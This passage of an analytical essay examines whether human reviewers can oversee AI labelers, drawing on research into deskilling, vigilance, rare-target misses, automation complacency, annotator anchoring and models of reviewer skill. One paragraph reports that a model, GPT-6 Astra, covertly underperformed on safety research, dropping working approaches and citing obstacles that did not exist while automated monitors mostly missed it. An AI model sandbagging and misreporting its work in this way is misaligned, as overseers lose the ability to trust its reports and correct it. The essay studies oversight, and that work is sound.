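The AI helped less experienced doctors while it was on. After its removal, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level once the researchers adjusted for the mix of patients. Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study, and the Norwegian team offers a way to reconcile their results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when researchers tested them without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect may therefore disappear once people get used to working alone again.

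The Norwegian trial is not precise enough to rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also excluded growths under five millimeters, which may be where attention slips first. The AI made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors while it was on. If they paid it little attention, they would not have come to rely on it.

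*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence for harm from relying on AI comes from single or weakly designed studies and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems fair for colonoscopy, where one study found a quick drop and two found no lasting one. All three results are consistent with doctors looking less carefully while an AI is part of their working day.

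None of these studies tested anything like routing. The doctors still examined every patient from beginning to end, and in Poland and Japan they did many of the examinations without AI. Their situation is closer to that of a rater who judges every pair with the AI's suggested label in view. The Japanese and Norwegian results are mildly reassuring about that arrangement, but they provide little evidence about a rater who no longer judges 94% of the cases.

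### Programmers learning something new

The pilots and doctors had mastered their work before automation arrived, but later reviewers may not have. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people in roughly that position. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for doing several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before, and understanding it requires some new concepts. Half could use an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Afterward, everyone took a quiz without AI.

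The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. (The paper calls this a 17% difference, but it is 15% of the total.) The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, because some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. The group without AI scored higher even though four of its members ran out of time before finishing the second task.

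Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to find out why. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, while the typical participant with AI ran into one. Fixing many of the extra errors required understanding how Trio works, so participants without AI probably learned partly by struggling with them.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter as much as whether they had it. Four participants had it write all the code, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Another four repeatedly asked it to find and fix their bugs, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The groups were very small, and because participants chose their own approaches, the better learners may have been more capable or more curious to begin with. Still, the pattern is consistent with people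 learning from the parts of the work they do themselves.

The experiment lasted one hour and covered one library, and the participants had no reason to care whether they remembered it. Anthropic, where the work took place, describes them as mostly junior engineers, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience. The experiment is evidence about experienced people learning something new, whereas a new reviewer would have more to learn and much more time to learn it.

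Raters also get less feedback than programmers, who see an error message within seconds, so raters may have less learning to lose. However, Google DeepMind's fact-checkers apparently improved with practice. Shen and Tamkin's result on bugs is the most relevant to reviewers, because their job is to find mistakes in work a machine has finished.

A longer experiment had a similar result. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a study by Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani in which more than 200 chess students trained for three months with an AI tutor. All of them got automatic tips at important moments, and half could also ask for help at any time, including the best next move. Students who got only the automatic tips improved by 64%, and those who could also ask for help improved by 30%. The gap was still there weeks after training ended. The second group used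 the extra help sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking for the best move every three or four turns. Some said in interviews that they knew this was bad for their chess.

The article mentions no group that trained without AI, so the experiment compares two kinds of help. Both groups got better, but help on demand slowed learning for strong and weak players alike.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

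Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found an effect that appears too quickly for forgetting to explain it. In their first experiment, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and another group worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of them, and the group that had worked alone solved 73%. The AI group also skipped more problems (20% against 11%), although skipping earned them nothing.

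The researchers point out a flaw in that experiment. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone bad at fractions could pass by copying from the AI. In a second experiment, with 585 people, they screened everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) no longer was. The second experiment is therefore stronger evidence of worse performance than of giving up.

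Most of the damage was among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and did worse than on their pretest. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as those without AI. As with the programmers, nobody assigned people to these groups.

Ten minutes can't erase what someone learned about fractions at school. Part of the gap must come from practice, since the people working alone had just warmed up on a dozen problems. Another part probably comes from effort, because going back to working something out yourself is annoying after a machine has been doing it for you, and nobody's pay depended on the answers. A company's reviewers have more at stake, but they switch between AI-labeled cases and their own judgment all day, so whatever happens in those ten minutes could happen to them many times a week.

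### Lost, never gained or held back

These experiments show at least three things that can lower unaided performance (how well people do once the AI's help is gone). They would affect a labeling company at different times and call for different responses.

People may put in less effort when a machine usually does the work, looking less closely or giving up sooner even though they still have the skill. Liu and Christian's experiments suggest that this can begin within minutes, and it is the simplest explanation for a drop in veteran Polish doctors' performance within three months. It should also be the easiest problem to reverse, since nothing has to be relearned. A company would see it in its first reviewers almost immediately, and might mistake it for lost skill.

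People may also lose a skill they once had, so that they fail even when they try. The best evidence is the 1971 experiment with pilots who stopped flying, whose thinking skills declined first. The results from Casner's pilots are consistent with this pattern but don't prove it. For raters, this kind of loss would take months or years. The Japanese doctors, who kept doing many of their examinations unaided, showed no sign of it, but it is unknown how much practice prevents it or whether a reviewer with 60 cases a week would be as safe.

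Alternatively, people may never gain the skill. Shen and Tamkin measured this effect, and the chess students experienced it to a lesser degree. It has the best experimental support of the three, because researchers randomly assigned people to conditions and tested them afterward. Reviewers hired after a company adopts the AI labeler are at risk, and a refresher course can't restore a skill they never had.

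Failure to learn a skill in the first place is also the hardest problem to notice from inside a company. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data companies collect about AI use show how well people apply the skills they have, but reveal little about whether new people are acquiring any. The paper adds that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale. A company that gives reviewers the same test every year and looks only for falling scores can miss those who never had the skill, because their scores may not change.

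## Whether people can catch the rare errors of an AI labeler that is usually right

A reviewer who has lost no skill can still miss a bad label because bad labels are uncommon. If an AI labeler is right 99 times in 100, someone checking a random sample of its work has to stay alert through long runs of correct labels. Bainbridge thought people were poor at this because their attention fades. Psychologists have since found that people also miss things that are rare, because they are rare, and miss things because a machine has been behaving the same way for a while.

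Most of the experiments used clocks, luggage, X-rays or cockpit gauges. Vu, Haase and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on how people work with automation in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), and warned against applying findings about complex technical systems directly to office work. Whether an effect applies to labeling depends largely on whether it requires people to watch something as it happens. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which often uses data collected over days or weeks to retrain or redesign the system. Reviewers of stored labels read one label at a time, but they can work at the slower pace of systemic oversight.

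### Two hours in front of a clock

During the Second World War, British radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay looking for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked for help, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies.

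Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a test in which a pointer moved around a blank white dial, one step every second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 movements, and participants had to report each skip. Some of them did this for two hours. Their detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone message urging them to try harder also helped, but telling them in advance when to be especially alert did not.

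This effect depends heavily on watching in real time. Anyone who glanced away could miss a skip, whereas a label stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) pooled 37 vigilance studies and found that the loss was small for stationary signals and larger for moving ones. Teichner attributed the larger loss to tired eyes, but he also said that none of the available studies was really acceptable by his original criteria. Reviewers can also stop after half an hour, unlike radar operators over the Atlantic.

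The reason for the decline may matter more to reviewers than the decline itself. People can report fewer signals because they have become worse at recognizing them, or because they now want more evidence before reporting one. Many studies point to greater caution, perhaps because people learn during the experiment how rare the signals are. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, show that researchers have argued about this since the early 1960s. They add that some observers may simply have stopped looking, which produces much the same data. A reviewer can do any of these things even when the label stays in view. For example, a reviewer who notices an odd citation but clicks "agree" after remembering that the last 300 labels were fine now wants more evidence before disagreeing.

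### Cancers that radiologists found the second time

Rare targets are harder to find even when people can look for as long as they like. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search pictures somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

The volunteers controlled the pace, so fleeting signals can't explain the difference. Wolfe's team proposed that after a long run of pictures without a target, people stop searching each new picture sooner. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected a less worrying cause, that people saw the target but had already pressed the "nothing here" key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, birds, fruit and clothes, and let half of them press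 another key to reverse their previous answer. For those people, the effect of rarity largely disappeared.

| Search task | Missed when half the cases had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures resembling baggage scans (Wolfe's team) | 7% | 30% (1 case in 100) |
| Tools among objects, no corrections allowed | 10% | 31% (1 in 50) |
| Tools among objects, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% (1 in 50) |
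| Mammograms read by specialists | 12% | 30% (about 1 in 100) |

Slips of the finger are a plausible explanation when people take less than three seconds per picture, but a poor one for the radiologists in the last row. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) secretly added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 healthy ones to a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of all cases. Each test case went to one of 14 specialists, none of whom reported recognizing it as a plant. Nine months after that phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, knowing that it was a study.

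The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. So the cancers were visible, and the specialists had the skill to see them.

Of these experiments, this one is most like reviewing stored labels, because the radiologists read saved images in batches, hours or days after the examination. But the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how common cancer was, so other differences could have contributed to the extra misses. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so lower motivation probably doesn't explain them.

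The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, sending 20% of the healthy cases for further tests, compared with 27% in the laboratory. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is in the direction expected if rarity makes people more cautious. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes this combination of fewer targets found and fewer false alarms as typical. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that rarity didn't change radiologists' overall ability to separate diseased images from healthy ones, although a later reanalysis suggested it changed how confident they were.

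When errors are rare, a vague sign of one is usually a false alarm, so caution about acting on it is often sensible. But a developer who pays for a check on an AI labeler wants reviewers to open the source and look at least sometimes when they notice such a sign.

Mind wandering may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked it in 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of cases, and attributed most of the missed rare targets to it. That would fit Casner's simulator study, in which pilots who reported more daydreaming also made more navigation errors.

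Targets can be much rarer than one in 100. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Thirty kinds appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted only 27% of those. Mitroff and Biggs, who analyzed millions of these searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, point out that one sign of breast cancer shows up in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. An AI labeler's mistakes could also be divided into kinds, some much rarer than others. Perhaps 1% of its labels are wrong, but only 0.01% may be wrong because it treated an invented court case as real.

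All the evidence so far concerns images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists studies that also found the low-prevalence effect with letters, road hazards and skin lesions. Comparing two long answers differs from scanning an image because the reader has to follow an argument, and the flaw may not be in any one place. But the effect does not require real-time watching, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that it has persisted despite many attempts to eliminate it. It is the effect most likely to apply to reviewers, and it is one reason to mix planted errors into their work.

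### The computer that watched the gauges

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people supervised an automated monitor, a setup that resembles reviewing an AI labeler's work. Forty people took part in two experiments with a simple flight simulation on a PC. They kept a target centered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer checked the gauges for faults. The computer sometimes missed a fault, and the person had to catch it.

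*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of those experiments, which had 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The computer caught 14 in every block for some participants and nine in every block for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine from block to block. Participants had ten seconds to respond to a fault the computer had missed.

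People whose computer alternated between catching more and fewer faults were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. People whose computer caught the same number every time did much worse, and the gap was substantial after about 20 minutes. It made no significant difference whether the steady computer caught 14 faults or nine. Even people whose computer missed almost half the faults stopped checking it properly, provided it missed the same number every time. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers turned off the computer's fault detection. The people used to a steady computer improved but never caught up with the others.

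An AI labeler's share of correct labels probably changes little from week to week until the developer updates it.

However, the effect disappeared when watching the gauges was the only task. People then caught faults very efficiently, whether the computer was steady or not. When they also had other tasks, they seem to have missed faults because their attention was on the joystick and the fuel, and the faults passed before they looked back. A reviewer whose only task is reviewing, with labels that stay available, is closer to the single-task condition. A reviewer with a quota of 1,000 labels a week is in between, since every minute spent on one label leaves less time for the others. Faults in the simulation were also common, with two or seven left for the person to catch every ten minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence about a machine that errs once in 1,000 cases.

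People's willingness to accept a machine's advice doesn't depend on time pressure. The Google DeepMind fact-checkers over-relied on a confident AI verdict even though they weren't monitoring anything in real time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, reports that both experts and novices follow wrong advice from decision aids, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

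### Suggestions that raised the AI's own score

The best experiment on this question that uses a labeling task is *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, the preregistered study of 410 annotators. In its main part, crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. They marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, such as "mistrust or skepticism" or "not wanting to get the virus". Five people judged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

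One group worked without help. Other groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as a plain list, as a list described as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. Annotators took longer with the suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 without them, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

But the suggestions had a large effect on the answers. A majority of annotators chose only 40% of GPT-4's themes when they worked without the suggestions, compared with 81–87% when they could see them. All five annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 38% of its themes when the form came already highlighted, and on 8% when they worked unaided.

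The researchers then did what a developer would do and used the human labels to grade GPT-4. They measured its performance with F1, a score that runs from 0 to 1 and combines two shares. Precision is the share of the AI's labels that people also gave. Recall is the share of people's labels that the AI also gave. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In an invented example, GPT-4 marks 20 excerpts as showing mistrust, unaided people mark ten, and six excerpts are on both lists. Measured against the people's list, GPT-4's precision is 6/20, its recall is 6/10, and its F1 is 0.40. If people instead see GPT-4's list before they answer and accept eight more of its choices, they mark 18 excerpts, 14 of which match. F1 rises to 0.74, even though GPT-4's list has not changed.

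In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when the researchers graded it against people who had worked alone, and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. Its F1 for the theme "health education and support" rose from 0.20 to 0.76, the largest gain. Meta's model Llama averaged 0.44 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had reviewed Llama's suggestions.

This would also mislead anyone who used the labels to learn about the conversations. Unaided annotators found "basing decisions on data" in four of the 200 excerpts, which made it the rarest of the personal reasons for getting vaccinated. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19.

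GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with unaided people, so adding a second model wouldn't have exposed the problem.

### What an approval rate measures

Companies that use reviewers may be tempted to report how often they approve the AI's labels. The trouble is that this number mixes the quality of the labels with the leniency of the reviewers. If reviewers approve every correct label and some of the wrong ones, then

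approval rate = share correct + share wrong × chance of approving a wrong label

If an AI labeler is right 95% of the time, and reviewers approve all of its correct labels and 80% of its mistakes, the approval rate is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80, or 99%. If another labeler is right only 80% of the time, and reviewers approve all of its correct labels and 95% of its mistakes, the approval rate is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95, which is also 99%. The second labeler makes four times as many mistakes, but its approval rate is the same. If reviewers grow more lenient, the approval rate can even rise while the labels get worse.

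GPT-4 may have been right about the themes. Annotators might have overlooked something in a rambling conversation and accepted the suggestion because it was good. The experiment can't rule this out, since the themes have no agreed right answer. The annotators were paying attention, as they failed only about 12% of the comprehension checks, with no significant change when they had AI suggestions. But the approval rate would look the same whether or not the suggestions improved their answers, so the researchers needed the group that never saw the AI's labels to tell the difference.

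A company with good reviewers might do better than the study's annotators, who were crowdworkers given a deliberately ambiguous task. The researchers suggest that experts might be better at resisting the AI's suggestions, but they didn't test any. Reviewers can also look up the answer to a factual question, whereas they can't check "resilience, connection and hope" that way.

### One label in 1,000

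Even a perfectly attentive reviewer can't find a fault that isn't in the sample. Suppose one AI label in 1,000 has a particular fault, such as preferring an answer that gives a dangerous drug dose. In the twenty-rater company, where the AI keeps 18,800 comparisons a week, that comes to about 19 faulty labels a week and nearly 1,000 a year. A reviewer checks 500 labels chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them has the fault is

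1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

So in about three reviews out of five, there is nothing to find. If the reviewer catches half the faulty labels they see, each label in the sample has a 0.05% chance of being faulty and caught, and the chance of catching any is

1 − 0.9995^500 ≈ 22%

The 50% catch rate is only an assumption. If the rate is 70%, as it was for the mammographers, the chance is about 30%. If it is 27%, as it was for players looking for ultra-rare items, the chance is about 13%.

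Finding no faults is therefore weak evidence that faults are rare. If a reviewer who catches half of all faults finds none in 500 labels, we can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 1.2%. At the twenty-rater company, there could still be more than 200 faulty labels a week. To have a 95% chance of catching even one example of a fault that occurs once in 1,000 labels, this reviewer would have to read almost 6,000 labels, which is six weeks of full-time work at the old pace.

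False alarms make the problem worse. Suppose the reviewer wrongly flags 5% of the good labels, which is a lower rate than the mammographers had. In 500 labels, that produces about 25 false flags, against an expected 0.25 correct ones, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct. Someone has to investigate every flag, and will probably tire of it well before reaching a correct one. The reviewer also learns to stop objecting after hearing 99 times that the AI was right.

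A second reviewer could check the flags. If this reviewer is as good as the first and judges independently, about one in 11 of the flags they confirm will be a real error, but they will also reject half of the real errors the first reviewer flagged.

Knowing where to look works much better. If the fault occurs only in questions about drug doses, which make up 1% of all comparisons, and the labeler gets a tenth of those wrong, the overall error rate is still one in 1,000. But a developer who suspects a problem with drug doses can have the reviewer read 500 of those comparisons, which the company collects in just under three weeks.

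| In 500 labels | Chosen at random | Drug-dose questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty labels, on average | 0.5 | 50 |
| Faulty labels the reviewer catches | 0.25 | 25 |
| Good labels flagged by mistake | 25 | 22.5 |
| Share of flags that are real | 1% | 53% |

The reviewer is no more skilled in the last column than in the one before it, and the fault is no longer rare, which should make it easier to spot. The table doesn't include this advantage. In practice, random sampling works well for estimating the labeler's overall error rate but is a poor way to find a specific rare fault.

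Some rare errors don't matter, because random errors mostly cancel out in training. The errors worth finding are severe, or are all wrong in the same direction on the same kind of question. A developer can find these efficiently only after somebody has thought to look for them.

### Problems that people noticed first

People sometimes notice a problem that nobody had thought to measure. For example, OpenAI reported in May 2025 that some expert testers had misgivings about the flattering GPT-4o update even though the metrics looked good.

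OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it drop approaches that were working and cite obstacles that didn't exist. The automated monitors mostly missed this.

In both cases, people had an advantage over the measurements because they didn't need to define the problem in advance. A tester can find a conversation strange and work out why later.

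Neither case shows that people can catch a one-in-1,000 error, though. The flattery affected ordinary conversations, so a tester could see it many times in an afternoon, and staff watched a model give up on one task after another. In both cases the problem recurred across many outputs, which made it easier to notice than a single bad label among 500 good ones.

We also hear about such hunches mainly when they turn out to be right. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that proves to be fine. If that happens before most releases, giving the metrics more weight than the testers in 2025 was a reasonable policy that failed once, but if it almost never happens, the company ignored a very reliable warning.

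OpenAI also responded differently in the two cases once people became suspicious. It released the GPT-4o update anyway. For GPT-6 Astra, it built matched tasks, some framed as safety research and some not, and compared the model's work on them. This let it measure the specific thing its staff had noticed, much as the developer who suspects errors in drug doses can check those instead of sampling at random.

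## Why a better AI checker can leave weaker human reviewers

Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training their operators. Gan and Gan give a reason to expect less investment instead, because an organization gains less from keeping its reviewers skilled as its automated checker improves. The managers in their mathematical model foresee that unused skill will fade, and they count the full harm of every error that slips through. They still cut practice when the checker improves, because that is the cheapest plan.

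The paper's example is a team that reviews changes to important software with help from an automated analysis service that is sometimes unavailable. In training feedback, the AI labeler is the closest equivalent to that service, and the errors to catch are bad answers that deserve a low score.

### Measuring a reviewer's ability

The share of errors a reviewer catches is a poor measure of skill, because someone who rejects everything catches them all. Gan and Gan use the sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", which also takes false alarms into account:

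d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of errors the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good work the reviewer flags. The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on a bell curve that has that percentage of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645.

A reviewer who catches 50% of errors with 5% false alarms has a d′ of 1.645. If the same reviewer starts demanding less evidence before objecting, and catches 78.9% of errors with 20% false alarms, d′ is still 1.645 because the reviewer is no better at telling good work from bad. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero.

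The model has three sources of evidence whose random errors are independent, and the square of d′ is their sum:

d′² = baseline evidence + human skill + checker's evidence

The squares of d′ add up for the same reason that averaging four independent measurements halves the random error. Halving the error doubles d′, which quadruples its square. Gan and Gan set the baseline, which is what people can see without training for the task, at 0.25.

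In the middle case, reviewers with a working checker catch 91.1% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. Their d′ is 1.348 + 1.645 = 2.993, so d′² is about 8.96. Without the checker, they catch 50.0% at the same false-alarm rate, which gives a d′ of 1.645 and a d′² of about 2.71. The checker accounts for the difference of 6.25. Of the remaining 2.71, the baseline accounts for 0.25 and human skill for 2.46.

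### What one more unit of skill buys

A good AI checker leaves few errors for human reviewers to catch, so extra reviewer skill prevents fewer errors. The model's formula shows how quickly the value of extra skill falls as the checker improves. The table starts with reviewers at the middle organization's skill level and adds one unit of skill.

| Checker | Extra errors caught per 1,000 |
|---|---|
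| Out of service | 110 |
| Least informative | 67 |
| Middle | 23 |
| Most informative | 1 |

Reviewer skill helps most when the checker is out, but in the illustration a working period is followed by an outage only 3% of the time. Over the next period alone, the extra unit of skill should catch about 26 more errors per 1,000 with the middle checker and about four with the best one, though it takes the same effort to maintain in both cases.

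Gan and Gan simulated an organization that minimizes the long-run cost of errors, practice and training. Practice means doing some routine work by hand, which is slower than leaving it to the machine.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill | Errors caught, checker working | Errors caught when it first fails | After ten periods without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
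| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organization with the best checker drops practice and keeps only a little cheap training. When the checker fails after a long stretch without a failure, which is the worst case, its reviewers catch 21.5% of errors. That is not much better than the 12.6% that people with no training for the task would catch. Averaged over all the simulated outages, reviewers catch about 28% in the first period. They recover quickly because the organization starts rebuilding their skills at once.

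These organizations bear all the harm their errors cause. An organization that has the middle checker but bears only 30% of the harm keeps 0.57 units of skill instead of 2.46, and catches 23% of errors at the start of an outage instead of 50%. An AI company may be closer to this second case, since some of the harm from a badly trained assistant falls on its users.

### Skill and effort can also cost more

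The result depends on people adding information while the checker works. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a single firm in which human skill pays off only when the AI fails. In that setting, an AI that does better work while it is running doesn't by itself make skill less valuable. But when an AI seldom fails, people have fewer failures to learn from. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula, based on Singh and colleagues' model, for the share of cases people must work themselves to keep their skill constant:

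share = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from its failures, and γ is how fast their skill erodes on the cases they leave to it. If φ and γ are equal, people must work on 91% of cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. People in the twenty-rater company judge 6% of cases.

Those figures assume that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. *The Institutional Window* also considers that they might. If a correct case teaches half as much as a failure, the shares become about 65% and 66%, so the AI's reliability hardly matters. Someone comparing two answers probably learns something even when the AI labeler is right, so this effect may be weak in labeling.

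As an AI gets more accurate, it also becomes more expensive to motivate people to check its work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies annotators who can check an AI's suggested label or simply submit it. Suppose checking a label takes a cent's worth of effort and catches half of the AI's mistakes, and the company pays a bonus for every correct label. If the AI is wrong one time in 20, checking raises the chance of a bonus by 2.5 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 40 cents to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong one time in 1,000, the bonus must be at least $20, and the company pays it on nearly every label.

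Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. They extend work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes as a "human-AI contracting paradox". These results assume rational workers who care only about money and effort, while many reviewers presumably also want to do the job well. Still, a company could maintain its reviewers' skills and get little benefit from them because the reviewers put in too little effort.

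### Expected harm and a guaranteed minimum

In Gan and Gan's simulation, the best checker still reduces errors overall. Averaged over working periods and outages, the organization with the least informative checker misses 15.0% of errors, and the one with the most informative checker misses 8.8%. During outages alone, the figures are 23.0% and 41.3%. The checker is out of service a fifth of the time, so 1,000 errors spread evenly over time would divide roughly like this:

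| | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Missed while the checker works (of 800) | 104 | 5 |
| Missed during outages (of 200) | 46 | 83 |
| Total missed | 150 | 88 |

An organization that wants to minimize expected harm should prefer the second column, which has 99 fewer missed errors while the checker works and only 37 more during outages. But an organization that has promised to catch at least half of all errors at all times will break that promise during outages.

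The two aims differ because expected harm weights each situation by how often it occurs. If outages become rarer, errors made during them add less to expected harm, so the organization has less reason to prepare. A guarantee applies in full however rare outages are, and it doesn't require an estimate of their frequency, which an organization's own records seldom show.

Gan and Gan calculate the cost of guaranteeing that reviewers can always catch 50% of errors without the checker. When all three organizations start with the same skill, the guarantee adds no cost for the first two, because their lowest-cost plans already meet it. For the organization with the best checker, it raises the cost per period by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807, which is still well below the middle organization's 1.203. But if the organization with the best checker only minimizes expected cost, it won't adopt the guarantee.

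The better aim for training feedback depends on the kind of error. Random mistakes mostly cancel out, so a developer can reasonably aim for a low average error rate. A fault that makes the assistant recommend dangerous drug doses is a better candidate for a guaranteed minimum of quality, because thousands of correct labels on other subjects don't offset it.

### Keeping skill in reserve

An organization can plan to retrain people once the checker fails, but the training won't help with decisions made before it takes effect. The reserve rule says how much skill the organization needs at the start of an outage:

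starting skill = required skill / (share that survives each period)^(delay − 1)

Suppose reviewers need one unit of skill, lose 10% of it each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the outage begins. Their existing skill has to last through the decision at the start and the three after it. If they start with exactly one unit, their skill falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have enough for all four decisions, they must start with 1/0.9³, or 1.372 units, which declines to 1.235, 1.111 and finally 1. With an eight-period delay, they would need to start with about 2.09.

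A stricter target, catching 90% of errors without the checker at a 5% false-alarm rate, requires 8.31 units of skill, over three times what the middle organization keeps. With the same loss and the four-period delay, that organization would have to start with about 11.4 units.

The rule assumes that no training is under way when the outage starts and that checking by hand during it doesn't maintain skill. If either assumption is wrong, the reserve can be smaller. An organization can also accept more false alarms for a while. With a 20% false-alarm rate instead of 5%, reviewers at the organization with the best checker would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of an outage instead of 21.5%. A developer with plenty of labels may lose little by setting aside a fifth of the good ones.

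Gan and Gan note that an organization may need no human reserve if it can safely delay its decisions. A developer can usually pause training, so the reserve rule matters in labeling mainly when the developer won't pause or doesn't know that it should.

### Where the model fits labeling poorly

All of these percentages come from a simulation whose parameters Gan and Gan chose to illustrate the mechanism. One parameter is a 15% loss of skill per period, but they don't say how long a period is. If raters' judgment fades slowly or not at all, as two of the colonoscopy studies would suggest, a company could cut practice and lose little. The model shows that a sensible organization might let skill decline, but it doesn't estimate how much skill a real organization would lose.

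The main result always holds in the model if the organization accepts a false-alarm rate above 2.28%, but it can reverse under a stricter limit. If the checker is weak, improving it can then make human skill more valuable, and vice versa. Under a strict limit, reviewers object only when the evidence is very strong, and the evidence for most errors falls well short of that threshold. A slightly better checker brings the evidence for more errors close to the threshold, where a little extra skill is enough for reviewers to catch them.

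This exception could matter for labels. At a 5% false-alarm rate, false alarms would far outnumber one-in-1,000 errors, so a company looking for such errors would want a rate far below 2.28%. Gan and Gan show that a better checker still reduces investment in skill at any false-alarm rate if the checker and the baseline evidence together already catch at least half of the errors. A good AI labeler probably meets that condition for common mistakes. It may not for rare kinds of mistakes that it almost never catches, and improving it on those could make skilled reviewers more valuable.

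The model also assumes that people combine their own evidence with the checker's as well as possible, so more evidence never hurts. But seeing the AI's full output made the practiced fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study less accurate on sentences where the AI had low confidence. If reviewers defer to the AI, their skill adds even less while the AI is working, which would give a company another reason not to pay for that skill.

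Routing departs from Gan and Gan's model in a different way. In that model, reviewers apply their skill to the same cases as the checker, but routing sends people only the cases the labeler marks with low confidence. People's skill therefore adds nothing on high-confidence cases, however good or bad the labeler is. A better labeler would still make skill less worth paying for, but mainly because fewer cases would reach people.

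### Failures nobody announces

In Gan and Gan's model, everyone knows when the checker is out of service. But an AI labeler can keep producing scores after they have stopped being useful, and the model's reserve calculation begins only once somebody recognizes the failure.

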